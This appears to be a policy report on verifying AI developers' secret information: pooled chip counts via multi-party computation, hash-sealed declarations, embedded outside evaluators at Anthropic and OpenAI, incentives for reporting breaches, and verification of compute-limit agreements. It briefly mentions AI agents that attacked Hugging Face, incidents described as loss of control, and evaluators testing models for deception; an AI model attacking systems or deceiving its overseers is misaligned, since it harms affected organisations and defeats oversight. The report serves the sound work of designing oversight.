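| A checker might see too much | Managed access and trusted evaluators | Who chooses the checker and controls what it publishes |
| A report could lead to a fine or a lawsuit | Legal protection for those who report promptly | Harm that deserves punishment |
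| Others would benefit without contributing | Access only for contributors | Worthless contributions |
| Managers want to hide bad news | Whistleblower channels | Problems that no employee has noticed |
| A high figure would bring a stricter limit | Inspection, since secrecy doesn't help | The other secrets at the inspected site |

### Adding up secret figures

Suppose three developers hold 40, 70 and 90 thousand chips. Each splits its figure, in thousands, into three parts. It picks two parts at random between 0 and 999, then chooses the third so that the last three digits of the sum give its figure. If the first developer's parts add up to 1,040, for example, the total counts as 40.

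| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Sum modulo 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 500 | 300 | 240 | 40 |
| Second developer | 100 | 650 | 320 | 70 |
| Third developer | 800 | 20 | 270 | 90 |
| Column sum modulo 1000 | 400 | 970 | 830 | 200 |

Each developer keeps one part and sends one to each of the others, so the first developer ends up with the first column, the second with the second, and the third with the third. Each then publishes only the sum of its column. The three sums add up to 2,200, which counts as 200, so the developers hold 200 thousand chips between them. The first developer received a 100 from the second and an 800 from the third, but these are random numbers that would have been just as likely if the holdings had been different.

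The same method can count how many developers have crossed a danger threshold if each enters 1 for yes or 0 for no. A regulator would learn, for example, that two of six had crossed it, but not which two to inspect.

Secure multi-party computation already has practical uses. In 2008 about 1,200 Danish farmers used it to trade contracts for growing sugar beet, so that the only company that bought their beet couldn't learn from their bids how well they were doing. In 2017 more than 100 employers around Boston used a similar method to measure the gap between men's and women's pay without disclosing their payrolls. An AI company would have a stronger reason to lie than these participants did if it expected the pooled total to lead to limits on its chips.

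If the first two developers share their figures with each other, they can subtract their combined 110 from 200 and find that the third holds 90. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because the subtraction works with any exact total. A larger group makes it harder, since nine of ten members would have to cooperate to expose the tenth. Rounding the total also helps. If it were published only to the nearest 50 thousand, the first two could work out only that the third holds between 65 and 115. Publishing totals repeatedly can also reveal one developer's holdings. If a fourth developer joins and the total rises from 200 to 260 while the others' holdings stay the same, everyone learns that the newcomer has 60.

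A false input gives a false total. If the third developer enters 50 instead of 90, the published total is 160 and nothing looks wrong. In an ordinary register, an analyst could compare the 50 with an outside estimate of the electricity supply at that developer's sites. Here the analyst can check only the total. Developers are willing to take part because their entries are secret, but that secrecy also makes it easier for them to lie.

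### Sealed declarations

Lying would be riskier if each developer had to commit to its figure before the calculation, so that an inspector could check it later. A developer can do this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string or find a different text that produces it. The developer combines its figure, such as "90,000 chips", with a long random number that it keeps secret, and publishes the hash of the two together. If it left out the random number, a rival could hash every figure up to a million and see which one matched.

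Suppose each of the three developers seals a record of its holdings and the parts it sent out, and an inspector then opens one seal at random and counts that developer's chips. The inspector would have a one-in-three chance of catching the third developer's false 50 each time, and only the inspector would see a real figure.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applies sealed declarations to North Korea. The United States has wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but that list would also identify targets if the talks failed. Under the proposal, North Korea would seal the whole list at the start and open it one site at a time as the talks progressed.

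Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points over North Korea, about a mile apart, and give every point its own hash, even where there is nothing to declare. A computer hashes these hashes in pairs and repeats the process on the results until only one hash is left. North Korea would publish only this final hash. To disclose one site, it would reveal the site's entry and the few hashes that connect it to the published one. Anyone could then confirm that the entry was in the original declaration without learning about any other site. Each entry can also have layers, so North Korea might reveal a site's location first and its number of warheads only just before an inspection.

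If American intelligence suspected a site that North Korea hadn't yet opened, it could name the coordinates and ask for proof of what the declaration contained for that location. A site missing from the declaration would get a special inspection. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk gives North Korea a reason to declare everything at the start. But each question would show North Korea what American intelligence suspected, and each honest answer could confirm a target for the United States, so the two sides would probably need to limit the number of questions.

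The order of inspections also matters. If North Korea declared 100 sites and gave false inventories for 5 of them, inspectors who picked 10 sites at random would have about a 42% chance of visiting at least one of the five. If North Korea chose the order, as it might prefer to, it could leave all five until last.

Glaser and Philippe (2017) suggested the idea for warhead stocks before the North Korean proposal, in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, because most states were reluctant to declare their stocks. A state could also use it without a treaty partner. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a state that promises to limit its silo-based missiles. A publicly generated random number would help select silos, and satellites would photograph them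 to show that they were empty.

As far as public accounts show, researchers have tried similar methods for AI only on a small scale. In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed that a developer seal a record of its training data and of the model at various stages of training, so that a checker could later test whether the record was true. They experimented with GPT-2, which is far smaller than current models. The hash tree itself is proven, since web browsers already rely on public logs of security certificates that use one.

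Sealing test results could later show what a developer knew and when, which was a central question in the Medicare breach. But if a developer never sealed an alarming result, nobody would see that it was missing. Developers would therefore have to seal something on fixed dates even when they had nothing to report, much as the North Korean grid includes its empty points. The pooled results also couldn't be used to set policy until developers opened the seals.

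Anyone who publishes a seal also has to trust the cryptography for as long as the contents stay sensitive. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that American security agencies and eight large technology companies called in early December 2026 for a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in cryptography. This doesn't mean the hash functions in these schemes have failed. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions, so that the seal holds as long as one of them does. A participant can reseal its figures if a method starts to look weak, but it can't retrieve copies of the old seal that rivals have already saved.

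### Letting a checker in

Someone still has to check that a declaration matches what it describes. In arms inspections, hosts can limit what inspectors see, a practice called managed access. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can demand a challenge inspection of almost any site in another member's territory. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and remove papers, and it may insist that chemical analysis show only whether banned substances are present. No member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so these rules have been little tested against a hostile host.

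A device can further limit what inspectors see. Researchers have designed sensors with an "information barrier", which measure a warhead but show the inspector only whether it passes. For this to work, the host has to believe that the device keeps no other information, and the inspector has to believe that the host hasn't rigged it. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman says the host needs "demonstrable control" over the information. Hosts have reason to be suspicious, because American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, which both governments quietly accepted.

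Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute play a similar role when they test models before release. Developers show their models to officials rather than competitors, which addresses their fear of rivals but not of regulators. The institute may also want to keep its test questions secret. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit, worked with Anthropic and the British institute on a way to hide both the model and the questions. They ran the test inside a protected part of a computer chip that neither side could read, though they used the old GPT-2 rather than a current model.

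Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is too late, because a model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, as with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

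### What the September pledges had produced by December

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". On 18 September more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on the findings.

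Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm that doesn't seem to meet the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a much more independent arrangement with METR, the non-profit that had measured GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors.

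| Evaluator | Developer | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Internal systems, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Anthropic can remove certain details, such as customer data and parts of a model's design |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Training, tests and internal use, for four months | OpenAI approves which employees it may talk to |
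| METR | OpenAI | OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, for six weeks from early December | It may not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some, such as information on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can see this information and publish only its conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received office space and company hardware and can publish without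 Anthropic's prior approval. But UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that SecureBio, a biosafety group in the lowest of three tiers of evaluators, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

METR's earlier work shows the value of publishing without permission. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything. But under such terms, the public might never learn that a vetoed review existed, so readers can infer little from published reviews about how often a company objects.

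METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, drew on a private version of the company's report and a large amount of other confidential data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential details, and METR could disclose that details had been removed and whether the findings depended on them. Readers therefore learned of a disagreement that Anthropic's own report would not have revealed, without seeing any of the underlying figures.

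OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. But Transluce accepts no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will therefore learn of any alarming result from an internal-only model, even though the public will not.

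Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves both the members of the research teams and the employees they may speak to. A researcher told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal chat, where employees might mention problems they would leave out of a formal document. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. No law requires these arrangements, so both companies can end them.

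These evaluators check one company at a time and don't pool information between companies. METR has agreements with both companies, which could allow it to apply the same method to each and publish comparable conclusions. It would then hold the secrets of two rivals, which would make it worth attacking. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, someone stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers didn't access anything sensitive.

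### Rewards for candour

A developer may fear the authorities more than its competitors. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Companies with similar records will notice that those records can end up in a lawsuit.

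Protection from liability can make it worthwhile for developers to report their own breaches. Suppose the authorities would fine a developer 100 if they discovered a breach, and they have a 20% chance of discovering it. Staying silent then costs the developer 20 on average, so it reports only if the fine for a reported breach is below 20. If tips from employees raise the chance of discovery to 60%, the authorities can set that fine at almost 60 and reporting is still cheaper. They can therefore offer less protection where whistleblowers are active.

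In American aviation, one agency collects reports of mistakes and another punishes violations. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which removes the names. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI would need to exclude deliberate neglect from protection. It would also need to last longer than the US legal protection for companies that share signs of cyberattacks, which Congress has renewed only for short periods.

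Free riding needs a different incentive, such as letting only contributors read the pool. In the earlier example, a developer lost 2 by writing up a test result, and each of the other four gained 1. Under this rule, a developer would still lose 2 by contributing but would gain 4 from the others' reports, so it would contribute. British lenders share credit records under a similar rule, and generally see only the kind of data they supply. But a leading developer that already knows three-quarters of what the others would report would gain only 1, so it would stay out. Others might submit worthless reports to keep their access. The rule is also unsuitable for urgent warnings, because users of a developer shut out of the pool would remain exposed to an attack that its competitors had already guarded against.

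Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, had improved over time, and asked other developers to do the same. Competitors can use OpenAI's figures even if they don't publish their own.

Neither protection nor access helps when managers have decided to keep information secret, and employees may then be the only source. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. European whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

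Such laws protect reports to officials better than they protect conversations with evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if unfounded, such fear would lead employees to tell evaluators less.

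Apollo's agreement also limits how it can use what employees say. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumour, but if an employee gives a true account without documents and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can tell readers little more than that some information is missing.

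### Verifying an agreement on AI

Governments would need stronger evidence to limit AI development than to share information about it. Barnett builds on a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues to ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. States would move their large clusters into monitored data centres, where equipment attached to the chips would check for forbidden training runs.

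States that didn't trust the equipment could let inspectors see everything the chips were doing, but few would accept that. Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. This protects secrets best, because idle chips reveal nothing about a company's software, but it is also the most expensive option, because they earn nothing.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies arms control scholars' warnings to such schemes. One is Coe and Vaynman's transparency-security trade-off, the problem that evidence of compliance can also reveal secrets. Daley considers a milder agreement in which the United States and China would tell each other before starting any very large training run. A joint technical body would receive records of chip use and ask for managed access if something looked wrong.

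Even a narrow record can reveal a lot when combined with other information. If a developer's chips are busy for eleven weeks and then suddenly less so, a rival that sees the weekly figures can guess that a training run has finished and a new model is coming. Daley adds that a record of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing base is, and that a rival can store today's records and analyse them later with better AI.

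The developer could instead report once every three months, with only a yes or no. But a cluster at the threshold of the abandoned American reporting rule could complete a reportable run in about a month, so the answer might arrive two months after the model is finished. Reporting less detail protects the developer but sacrifices the early warning the agreement was meant to provide.

Daley says a verification system needs "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can separate the proof of compliance from everything else and check what the other side collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley stresses that this doesn't show that a whole system could resist a hostile state. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing why it is true, can limit what a message reveals, but a spy agency could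 still combine that message with satellite pictures and job advertisements.

Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. A state that fears spying provides less data, which raises doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement cite this doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which renew the fear of spying. The argument is plausible but untested, because no such agreement exists.

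Even with better instruments, governments still have to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes.

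Scientists from several countries spent two decades testing methods for detecting underground explosions, and negotiators used many of their ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants AI companies, chipmakers and government agencies to begin similar joint tests now, before governments have fixed their positions, and to work in much shorter cycles. Speed matters because AI models are easy to copy. Barnett notes that the files of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that a state might never be able to prove it had deleted every copy of a forbidden model.
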